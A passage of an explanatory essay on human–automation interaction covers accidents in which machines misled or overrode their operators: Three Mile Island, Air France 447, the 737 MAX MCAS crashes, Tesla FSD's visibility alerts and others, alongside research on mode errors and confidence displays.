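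The crew's response made the turn worse. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the lee helmsman reduced power only on the left side, and the right side kept turning the ship. The NTSB found that nobody on the bridge was checking how he followed orders, so nobody noticed the mistake. Sailors in a compartment at the back of the ship then tried to restore control and briefly turned the rudder further left by mistake. The bridge team did not press the emergency override button.

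Steering control had moved at 5:20:39, according to the timeline in Professional Mariner, and the ships collided at about 5:24. The crew had more than three minutes, many times longer than drivers get in Level 3 experiments, but spent much of it dealing with a steering failure that had not happened. The ten people on the bridge were enough to take over, but they needed to know which station had the steering.

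The NTSB blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also listed the crew's loss of situation awareness, meaning here a false belief about where steering control was. The design of the equipment also contributed. According to NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the crew was using a backup manual mode that allowed a "unilateral transfer of steering control", so the lee helm could take over the steering without the helmsman doing anything to give it up.

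## Systems that keep operators poorly informed

The helmsman of the USS John S. McCain reported a steering failure because his wheel had stopped working. Another station had control of the rudder, but to him this felt the same as a broken rudder. Operators have to diagnose faults from the information their equipment gives them, and in several well-known accidents that information was misleading. A more attentive crew might have coped better, but would have started with the same misleading information.

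### An autopilot that compensated until it could not

The Boeing 747 in Strauch's review that lost an engine and fell into a dive was China Airlines Flight 006, flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. The failed engine was the outer one on the right, so the uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, which held the aircraft straight but added drag.

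NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what followed. For about a minute and a half, the autopilot held the wheel 6 to 10 degrees to the left and the speed stayed near 250 knots. Then the engine stopped completely, the aircraft began to slow, and the autopilot turned the wheel further, eventually to 22.9 degrees. For most of this time, the attitude indicator showed the wings level or nearly level. The heading drifted by only about 4 degrees in three minutes. Apart from the falling speed, the only sign of trouble in the cockpit was the position of the wheel, which the captain was not holding and did not regularly check.

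The captain was watching the airspeed. He turned off the autopilot's altitude hold so that the aircraft could descend and regain speed, but by then it was already rolling through 20 degrees to the right. The nose did not drop fast enough, so about 20 seconds later he disconnected the autopilot altogether, with the bank now past 45 degrees. The aircraft rolled over and fell into cloud, and he regained full control only at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously hurt. Strauch later wrote that the autopilot disconnected itself when it reached its limit, but according to the NTSB the captain switched it off.

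The NTSB wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". This explains the first three minutes well but the last 20 seconds poorly, because by then the attitude instrument plainly showed the bank, right beside the airspeed indicator the captain was staring at. He had also been trained to disconnect the autopilot as soon as the engine failed. Crews on two earlier flights had dealt with a loss of power in the same engine without incident.

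The autopilot was approaching its limit for minutes, but the cockpit had no display of how close it was. An alert at half of the available wheel movement, for example, would have given the captain time to use the rudder. The NTSB's report recommended no changes to the autopilot or anything else.

### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out, as it should have. When the pressure had dropped, the control system cut the electric current holding the valve open, but the valve stuck open instead of closing.

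The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light depended on the current to the valve, so it went out when the control system commanded the valve to close, whether or not the valve actually closed.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the total, escaped in the first 100 minutes. A gauge seemed to show that the system had too much water, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing up the level where the gauge measured it. The operators responded by cutting back the emergency water supply, which made matters worse, and part of the reactor core melted.

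The operators could have used other instruments to correct the mistake. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, which normally means fluid is passing through. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators had grown used to high readings there. The tank that collected the escaping coolant had a pressure gauge, but it was on the back of the control panel, out of their sight. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open, and the operators had worked out what was wrong in about 20 minutes. Their problem was easier because their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power.

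As a fairly simple remedy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required a direct indication of whether such valves are open, from a sensor on the valve or a measurement of flow in the pipe beyond it. The same distinction between a command and its result matters wherever a screen reports that a machine has carried out an instruction. A designer who has measured only that the command was sent should label the indicator "command sent" rather than "valve closed".

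### One entry with two meanings near Strasbourg

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation is trying to do and how it reads the operator's inputs. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night. The crew planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. To set a descent on the A320, the pilot turns a knob, and a separate button determines whether the number is an angle or a speed:

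| Mode | What the panel showed | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | −3.3 | Descends at 3.3 degrees, or about 850 feet a minute at a typical approach speed |
| Vertical speed | −33 | Descends at 3,300 feet a minute |

The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the correct rate, and hit a wooded ridge about a minute after starting its descent. Of the 96 people aboard, 87 died.

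The French investigators could not prove what the crew had entered. They thought the pilots had most likely confused the two modes, either by forgetting to press the button or by pressing it without the intended effect. They did not exclude other explanations, including a fault in the panel. The pilots had several chances to notice the descent, since the main flight instruments showed how fast they were losing height. But both were new to the A320, with fewer than 250 hours on it between them, and they were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway after a change of plan. The aircraft had no system to warn the pilots they were close to the ground.

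Airbus later changed the panel so that it shows a vertical speed in full, as −3300, which is much harder to mistake for −3.3.

### Sarter and Woods on mode errors

A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the system's current one. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how pilots work with cockpit automation, made it a research subject in the 1990s. They argued that the problem was getting worse, and that better labels would not fix it, because pilots had to keep track of mode changes that nobody in the cockpit had made. A simple machine changes mode only when someone tells it to, but airliner automation also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or nears a speed limit.

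In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) listed questions that operators ask when they lose track of what the system is doing, such as "What will it do next?" and "How did we get into this mode?" He also gave the developers' usual reply, that the system performed as designed. Operators can lose track of a system even when it performs as designed, so asking whether the pilot or the machine failed seldom explains much.

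In a 1994 study, Sarter and Woods tested 20 pilots experienced on the Boeing 737-300 in a simulator. In one task the pilots had to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. The autothrottle was controlling the engines, so the power levers would move forward again if a pilot only pulled them back. Thirteen of the 20 did not realise that the autothrottle was active and did not switch it off, and only four handled the situation completely correctly. The pilots could run the automation well enough on an ordinary flight, and most of their difficulties came up in unusual situations with little time.

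In a later experiment, published in 2000, 18 A320 pilots flew a full simulated flight. They still made mode errors, but of a different kind. Few pressed the wrong control, but more often the automation did something they did not want and they intervened late or not at all. Sarter and Woods linked this to the newer system's ability to take significant actions without an immediate instruction from the crew.

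These studies were small and the researchers set traps deliberately, so they reveal gaps in what pilots know but not how often those gaps cause trouble in service. Two crashes are evidence that the problem also occurs on real flights. In the Amsterdam crash of 2009, a faulty height reading put the autothrottle into a mode meant for the last moments before touchdown, so it held the engines at idle. In the San Francisco crash of 2013, the autothrottle went into a mode in which it no longer controlled speed after the pilot flying pulled the levers back by hand.

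In both aircraft, the pilots' displays showed the name of the mode, but such labels can do little to keep pilots informed. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots looked often at speed, height and heading, and much less at the mode labels. They frequently failed to check a mode they had just selected or to notice one that had changed by itself.

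### Air France 447

In the first three accidents, the automation or its display gave the crew the false impression that things were normal. The crew of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, knew at once that something was wrong but had difficulty working out what it was.

The BEA, France's investigation authority, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked Air France 447's pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the investigators traced the accident to the resulting inconsistent speed readings, the loss of the autopilot and control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls.

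| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | At about 35,000 feet, the autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. One copilot takes over by hand. |
| Next 45 seconds | He pulls the nose up, and the aircraft climbs at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The stall warning sounds briefly. The speed on the left-hand display is invalid for 29 seconds and then recovers. |
| 2:10:51 | At about 37,500 feet, the stall warning starts again and keeps sounding. He continues to pull. |
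| Shortly after 2:11 | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and begins to fall. |
| About 2:11:40 | The captain returns. The measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| After 2:12 | The copilot pushes the nose down for a moment. The speeds become valid, and the warning sounds again. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. |

The sequence took less than four and a half minutes. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air, is too steep. The air then stops flowing smoothly over the wings, they lose much of their lift, and the aircraft drops. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down.

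The warning behaved so strangely because of a rule about bad data, described in ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*. When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the aircraft's systems treat the angle of attack as invalid and ignore it. In effect, the warning followed this rule:

warning sounds if (measured speed is at least 60 knots) and (angle of attack is too high)

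Silencing the stall warning below 60 knots is sensible on a runway, where a slow airflow can leave the angle sensors pointing anywhere. In the air, the warning stopped when the copilot held the nose up and the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the stall had deepened. When he correctly pushed the nose down, the speed rose above 60 and the warning came back. It would have seemed to him that pulling cured the problem and pushing caused it.

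That may have discouraged him from attempting the recovery, but it cannot explain why the aircraft stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it first stopped, and the pilots never mentioned it. Their displays did not show the angle of attack. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either thought the warning was false or took the shaking of the aircraft for a sign that they were flying too fast, which would lead a pilot to pull the nose up.

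Other cues were also poor. The flight director disappeared and came back several times. The BEA thought it may have encouraged the copilot to raise the nose, since it sometimes displayed nose-up commands. Meanwhile, the automatic trim moved the horizontal tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and left it there, making the stall harder to escape. The loss of the speed readings had also put the A330 into a backup state called alternate law. In its normal state, the aircraft limits the angle of attack however hard the pilot pulls on the stick, but alternate law lacks this protection. The main sign of the change was a short text message.

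The BEA attributed the accident only partly to the equipment. Lacagnina's *Sustained Stall* describes a startled pilot who unintentionally commanded the steep climb while levelling the wings in turbulence. The crew recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings but did not follow the procedure, which is to hold a known pitch and power setting. More than a dozen other crews had lost their airspeed readings while cruising in similar Airbuses and had kept control, so the cues did not make the accident inevitable. But nearly all of Casner's 747 pilots also set off the stall warning when their airspeed readings were false, which suggests that the situation was hard even for pilots in no real danger.

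### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

A current US investigation also centres on whether a machine warns its operator in time that its sensors are failing. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras, which work less well in glare, fog and dust. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and alert the driver.

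The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), suspects that this software does not work properly. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of a similar kind. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

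Tesla began developing an improved version of the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes the crash count may be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data that kept it from identifying crashes consistently.

NHTSA followed up on 2 July with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which raises the possibility that drivers did not know that FSD was impaired, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks Tesla to account for its publicity, including a post by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

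Drivers can see fog and glare, but they can't see how much of either the software can handle. A driver who squints into a low sun and feels the car steering smoothly has some reason to think that the system is working well, just as the China Airlines captain did when his wings stayed level. However, the 747's autopilot was turning the wheel further and further, which was a measurable sign of trouble that could have been displayed, while a camera system that has not detected that its view is poor has no such sign to display.

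NHTSA has not found that the cars have a defect, and nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. Tesla had until 12 August to answer the July letter, which appears to be the agency's latest published action. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the agency had sought a recall or closed the case.

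### Showing the system's confidence

If operators fail because they know too little about the automation, giving them more information about it should help. Several experiments have tested this by displaying the automation's confidence estimates.

Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people supervise a simulated self-driving car in snow. Some of them had a display showing the car's estimated ability to drive itself. When they needed to take over, these drivers did so faster than the others, although they had spent less time looking at the road. Johannes Beller, Matthias Heesen and Mark Vollrath (2013) tested a simpler signal, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, their 28 drivers kept a larger margin before a collision if they had the symbol.

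In an aviation study closer to the problem on Flight 447, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 flying instructors an aid that advised on ice building up on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they require opposite responses, so wrong advice is dangerous. Half of the instructors knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw its confidence level change from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that had turned out to be wrong.

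These results are encouraging because drivers and pilots did better when the automation failed. But the researchers had arranged when the automation would struggle, and the displays were accurate enough to be worth following. On a real road, the car has to estimate its own confidence. The estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the system is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Chuan Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of the time tended to be overconfident. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on images they had degraded, for instance with blur, and found that the estimates from every method became less trustworthy as the images got worse.

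That is a problem for a camera-based car, because drivers need the estimate most in glare and fog. It also makes Helldin's result less reassuring. Her drivers could safely look away because the display showed them when to look back. If the display were overconfident, drivers who relied on it in this way would be worse off than drivers who had no display and kept watching. A separate check, such as a second type of sensor or a direct measure of how far the cameras can see, avoids some of this problem because it does not depend on the estimate it is checking.

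### Showing what the system intends

Other displays show what the automation is about to do, or why. Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) tested spoken messages with 64 people in a simulated car that braked by itself. A message that only named the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving, probably because drivers could already feel the car braking and the message took up their attention without adding information about the road. Giving only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to better driving, and people preferred it. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but liked the messages least.

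More explanation also seems to help people who direct several robotic vehicles at once. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) gave 30 participants a computer agent that recommended plans with three levels of explanation. The first level showed only the plan, the second added the reasons for it, and the third added predicted results and uncertainties. With more explanation, participants were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and they did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

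Koen van de Merwe and colleagues came to a similar view in a review of 17 experiments on such displays. Most found better situation awareness or performance, generally with no added workload. However, the displays showed very different information from one experiment to another, and participants usually had little to do besides the task the display supported. A pilot who hardly looks at the mode labels during a normal flight may not look at a richer display either.

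None of this would clearly have helped the Volvo drivers on the test track, who saw the obstacle and waited for the car to brake. They needed to know that the car would not brake, and a display conveys that only if the driver notices something missing from it. If the display shows every vehicle the car has detected, a driver may notice that the one ahead is missing, but they would have to look down at the screen with about three seconds left.

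### Too many alarms

Alarms avoid this difficulty because people can notice them without looking at them. They work well one at a time, but in a serious failure many usually go off together, because one fault upsets many measurements and each has its own alarm.

At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident. The Kemeny commission found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

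The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994 followed the same pattern. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes or so before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, about one every 2.3 seconds, and many had the same priority. Guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, later suggested that operators can manage up to about 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a serious upset.

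Air France Flight 447 shows that removing the clutter is not always enough. The stall warning was loud, had high priority, and included the spoken word "stall". The pilots may not have heard it, because people under heavy load can fail to hear a sound at all. In a simulator experiment by Frédéric Dehais and colleagues (2014), 11 of 28 pilots missed an alarm about their landing gear while dealing with dangerous winds on the approach. Nobody can now establish whether the Air France pilots failed to hear the warning or heard it and disbelieved it.

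Designers can group alarms that come from a single cause, rank the rest, and hold back those that need no action. Airliners already do much of this, for example by silencing minor alerts during take-off. The risk is that designers have to decide in advance which alarms matter, and they may dismiss as trivial an alarm that proves important in a failure they didn't foresee. Tesla's change to its alert could reflect the same trade-off. Drivers will soon resent a chime for every patch of glare, but without the chime the only alert is a yellow message, which a driver looking elsewhere may miss.

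A crew with enough time can sometimes work through a large number of alerts. In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The pilots needed about 50 minutes to work through the resulting messages and checklists. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, and the aircraft remained controllable. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he had stopped trying to follow everything that had failed and asked what still worked.

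## Systems that resist or block the operator

The damaged Qantas A380 still responded to its pilots' controls. In other emergencies, operators have moved a control in the direction they thought right and the machine has done something else. This can happen in three ways:

- The automation opposes the operator, for example by raising an aircraft's nose while the pilot pushes it down.
- The automation ignores the operator, so moving the control has no effect.
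- The operator can override the automation, but only by a step that they do not know about or cannot perform in time.

All three happened on China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 that crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994.

### China Airlines 140

An airliner's horizontal tail has two moving parts that raise or lower the nose. The elevators, along the rear edge, move when the pilot pushes or pulls the control column. The stabiliser, the larger surface in front of them, tilts slowly as a whole. Pilots and autopilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser, so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case study of the accident, the A300's stabiliser has about three times the area of its elevators. If the stabiliser tilts far enough the wrong way, a pilot can push the column to its limit and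 still not get the nose down.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructs the last 100 seconds of the flight from the flight recorders. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away.

| Seconds after he triggered the lever | What happened |
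|---|---|
| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, engine power rises and the aircraft soon levels off. |
| 13 | One of the pilots switches on both autopilots, which are still in go-around mode. |
| 13 to 31 | The first officer pushes the nose down. The autopilot tilts the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. |
| About 43 | The autopilots go off, but the stabiliser stays where it is. |
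| 57 | The captain takes over at about 510 feet and pushes the column almost fully forward. |
| 66 | He gives up the landing. Engine power rises and the aircraft climbs steeply. |
| 86 | The aircraft has stalled at about 1,730 feet, and the nose drops. |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. |

A push of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in the landing and go-around modes. In those modes, the pilot's push moved the elevators, but the autopilot used the stabiliser to cancel the effect. The first officer also tried the trim switches on his control column, but these did nothing while the autopilot was on.

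The crew could have pressed the autopilot's disconnect button or turned the trim wheel between their seats by hand. But the manual was confusing because it described overriding the autopilot as a protection against faults, but elsewhere warned pilots not to do it when the autopilot was working normally. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the captain might have believed he could keep overriding the autopilot, perhaps because he had flown the Boeing 747. Once the autopilots were off, the trim switches worked again, but the captain used them only intermittently and probably did not realise what position the stabiliser was in.

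Little in the cockpit would have alerted the pilot that the stabiliser was moving. The trim wheel turned and a pointer moved, but both were down beside the pilots' seats, in the dark. While developing the A300-600, Airbus had included a sound that warned of stabiliser movement. The British regulator asked for it to sound less often during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was flying. An automatic protection against stalling then increased engine power, and because the engines hang below the wings, the extra thrust pushed the nose up further.

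Airbus already knew of incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991 in which pilots had struggled against the autopilot in the same way and recovered. In the first, the nose rose to 24 degrees. In June 1993, Airbus issued a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", so China Airlines decided to wait until the flight computers needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months before the crash. The investigators concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim. France, where Airbus is based, made it compulsory four months after the crash.

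The FAA's account is only partly fair in describing the investigation as focused mainly on crew error. The crew did continue the landing in a mode that the captain had twice pointed out, and the captain took over late. But at least five of the twelve causes listed by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concern the aircraft's design or the delay in changing it. The Commission also doubted that routine training could prepare crews for such situations, and asked Airbus and the French authorities to review the design, taking into account the limits of human thinking under stress.

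### Qantas 72

On an A300, the column moves the elevators mechanically. On later Airbuses, the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers calculate how far to move the elevators. To keep the aircraft from stalling, the computers also need a measurement of its angle of attack.

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The ATSB, Australia's accident investigation agency, found that brief spikes in the angle of attack readings had passed the flight control computers' checks. The computers normally averaged two of the three readings. If either of those two differed greatly from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike but failed when a second arrived 1.2 seconds after the first.

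The computers pitched the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon to correct a stall that was not happening. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it fell 150 feet. It then responded to his input, but had lost 690 feet in total by the time it began to climb. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and again did not respond to the captain's input for at least two seconds.

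In the first dive, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport and landed without further trouble, although alerts kept sounding and they could not silence them.

More skill or knowledge would not have helped the captain in those two seconds. He had already noticed that his instruments were unreliable and was flying by other instruments, and the ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate. Full control from the start might have let him reduce the dive, but people were probably already out of their seats by the time he could react.

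The case against the design is weaker than one might expect from the injuries. In more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340s, this was the only time the flaw had affected an aircraft's path. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have had a worse outcome, and it had occurred no more often than the certification rules allowed for a hazard of that severity. Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned the way its computers process the readings.

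### What MCAS did

False angle-of-attack readings contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tend to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it worked only in manual flight. In effect, it followed this rule:

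MCAS acts if (autopilot is off) and (flaps are fully retracted) and (measured angle of attack is too high)

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees higher. MCAS therefore acted on both flights soon after the crews retracted the flaps, although neither aircraft was close to a stall.

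MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds:

0.27 × 9.3 ≈ 2.5 degrees

The pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS input with the trim switches on their control columns. With the flaps retracted, the switches moved the stabiliser at only about 0.2 degrees a second, so undoing a full input meant holding a switch for more than 12 seconds. Boeing's first version of MCAS, meant only for high speeds, could move the stabiliser by just 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised the limit when it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect.

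When a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS reset, and if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later, it moved the stabiliser nose-down again. This made some sense when the angle really was high, since the aircraft might need more help. But a faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle whatever the pilots did. If a pilot reversed only 1.2 degrees of each 2.5-degree input, for instance, three inputs would leave the stabiliser 3.9 degrees further nose-down than before.

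Pilots naturally pull back on the column when the nose drops, but this did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. Boeing had to disable this feature for MCAS, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling the nose too high.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, but it started again after they retracted them. They then countered it more than 20 times over about six minutes. According to Indonesia's final report (2019), the captain handed control to the first officer shortly before the crash. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived.

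A different crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. When the captain switched the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and they flew to their destination trimming by hand.

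After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told 737 MAX crews to use these switches. The Ethiopian crew did so, but the stabiliser was already well out of position. Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019) gives its position in units of about one degree, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down:

| Event | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before MCAS first acts | 4.6 |
| MCAS acts for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
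| The captain partly corrects it | 2.4 |
| MCAS acts again 5 seconds later | 0.4 |
| The captain corrects it, and the crew cut off the electric motor | 2.3 |
| The crew cannot trim by hand | 2.1 |
| Electric power returns, and a pilot makes two brief corrections | 2.3 |
| MCAS acts for the last time | 1.0 |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' own trim switches. The pilots could then move the stabiliser only with the trim wheel beside their seats, which turns a long screw in the tail through cables. The wheel was hard to turn because the air was pressing on the stabiliser. This load rises with the square of the speed, so it is about twice as high at 340 knots as at 240. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft had passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The pilots were also pulling back hard to hold the nose up, and the force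 on the elevators added to the load on the screw.

Pilots of older 737s learned to relieve the load that made the manual trim wheel hard to turn. They briefly stopped pulling on the control column, which let the nose drop, then turned the wheel and pulled again. The technique lost height, and the Ethiopian crew had little to spare. Boeing had also dropped it from its manuals long before. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working. The crew then apparently switched the trim power back on, presumably to use the electric trim, and MCAS activated one final time.

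Slowing down would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia's final report (2022) gave too little coverage to the crew's handling of the aircraft, including the engine power. That criticism is reasonable, but an override that works only if a crew in an emergency also remembers to reduce power is a poor safeguard. An off switch is useful only if the operator can still control the system in the state it is left in, and this applies as much to stop commands for AI agents as to switches for trim motors.

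### What Boeing assumed about pilots

During development, Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", a category for remote possibilities that might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. This ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away any heavy force immediately and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

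Boeing had tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The crews therefore faced several problems that seemed to point to different causes, rather than the one clear problem the simulator pilots had to solve.

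None of the three Lion Air and Ethiopian crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the crews in the two crashes "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA and, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), called for more robust ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.

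This criticism extends beyond Boeing because the company's assumptions followed FAA guidance. Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. The NTSB's findings show that Boeing had measured responses to an easier problem than the one pilots would face. They do not show how many crews would have recovered, because the NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not judge the pilots' actions.

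### How Boeing changed MCAS

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. The FAA's *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary v 1* (2021) covers the design problems that Boeing had to address before the aircraft could return to service. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, with these changes to MCAS:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Used one at a time | Compares both, and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
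| Repeated inputs | Again 5 seconds after each correction | Once for each high angle of attack |
| Total movement | Could exceed what a pilot could counter by pulling | Always leaves the pilot enough control to counter it by pulling |

Pilots also had to train for an MCAS failure in a simulator. The trim wheel remained, but the revised checklist explains that slowing the aircraft makes the wheel easier to turn and that both pilots may need to turn it together.

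Comparing the sensors would have stopped MCAS on all three flights, since their readings differed by at least about 20 degrees each time. The limit on total movement is at least as important, because it would still protect the crew if both sensors gave the same wrong reading. After the redesign, a faulty sensor can still mislead the crew by setting off the stick shaker, which European regulators explicitly allowed crews to silence by pulling a circuit breaker.

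### Lufthansa 2904

Some systems block the operator on purpose. An interlock, for example, prevents an action until certain conditions hold. While an Airbus A320 is in the air, interlocks keep its pilots from using reverse thrust or the ground spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift after landing.

In May 1991, a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. But on 14 September 1993, a safeguard against such deployments delayed the braking of Lufthansa Flight 2904, an A320 landing in Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had added speed and banked slightly because they expected a crosswind, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind. The right wheels touched down about 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels about nine seconds later, 750 metres further on.

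When Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in 1993, its thrust reversers could not deploy until there was weight on both main landing gear legs. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, needed either that weight or fast-turning wheels, but the tyres were sliding on a film of water. Neither system worked until the left wheels touched down, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, killing two of the 70 people aboard. Polish investigators put most of the blame on the crew's decisions but also criticised the design.

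The pilots knew they were on the ground, but the sensors checked for narrower conditions, such as enough weight on each landing gear leg. Airbus later reduced the weight required. A lower threshold would help after a light touchdown, but it is also closer to conditions that could occur in flight, so engineers could not safely keep lowering it.

### Automation that saves an operator

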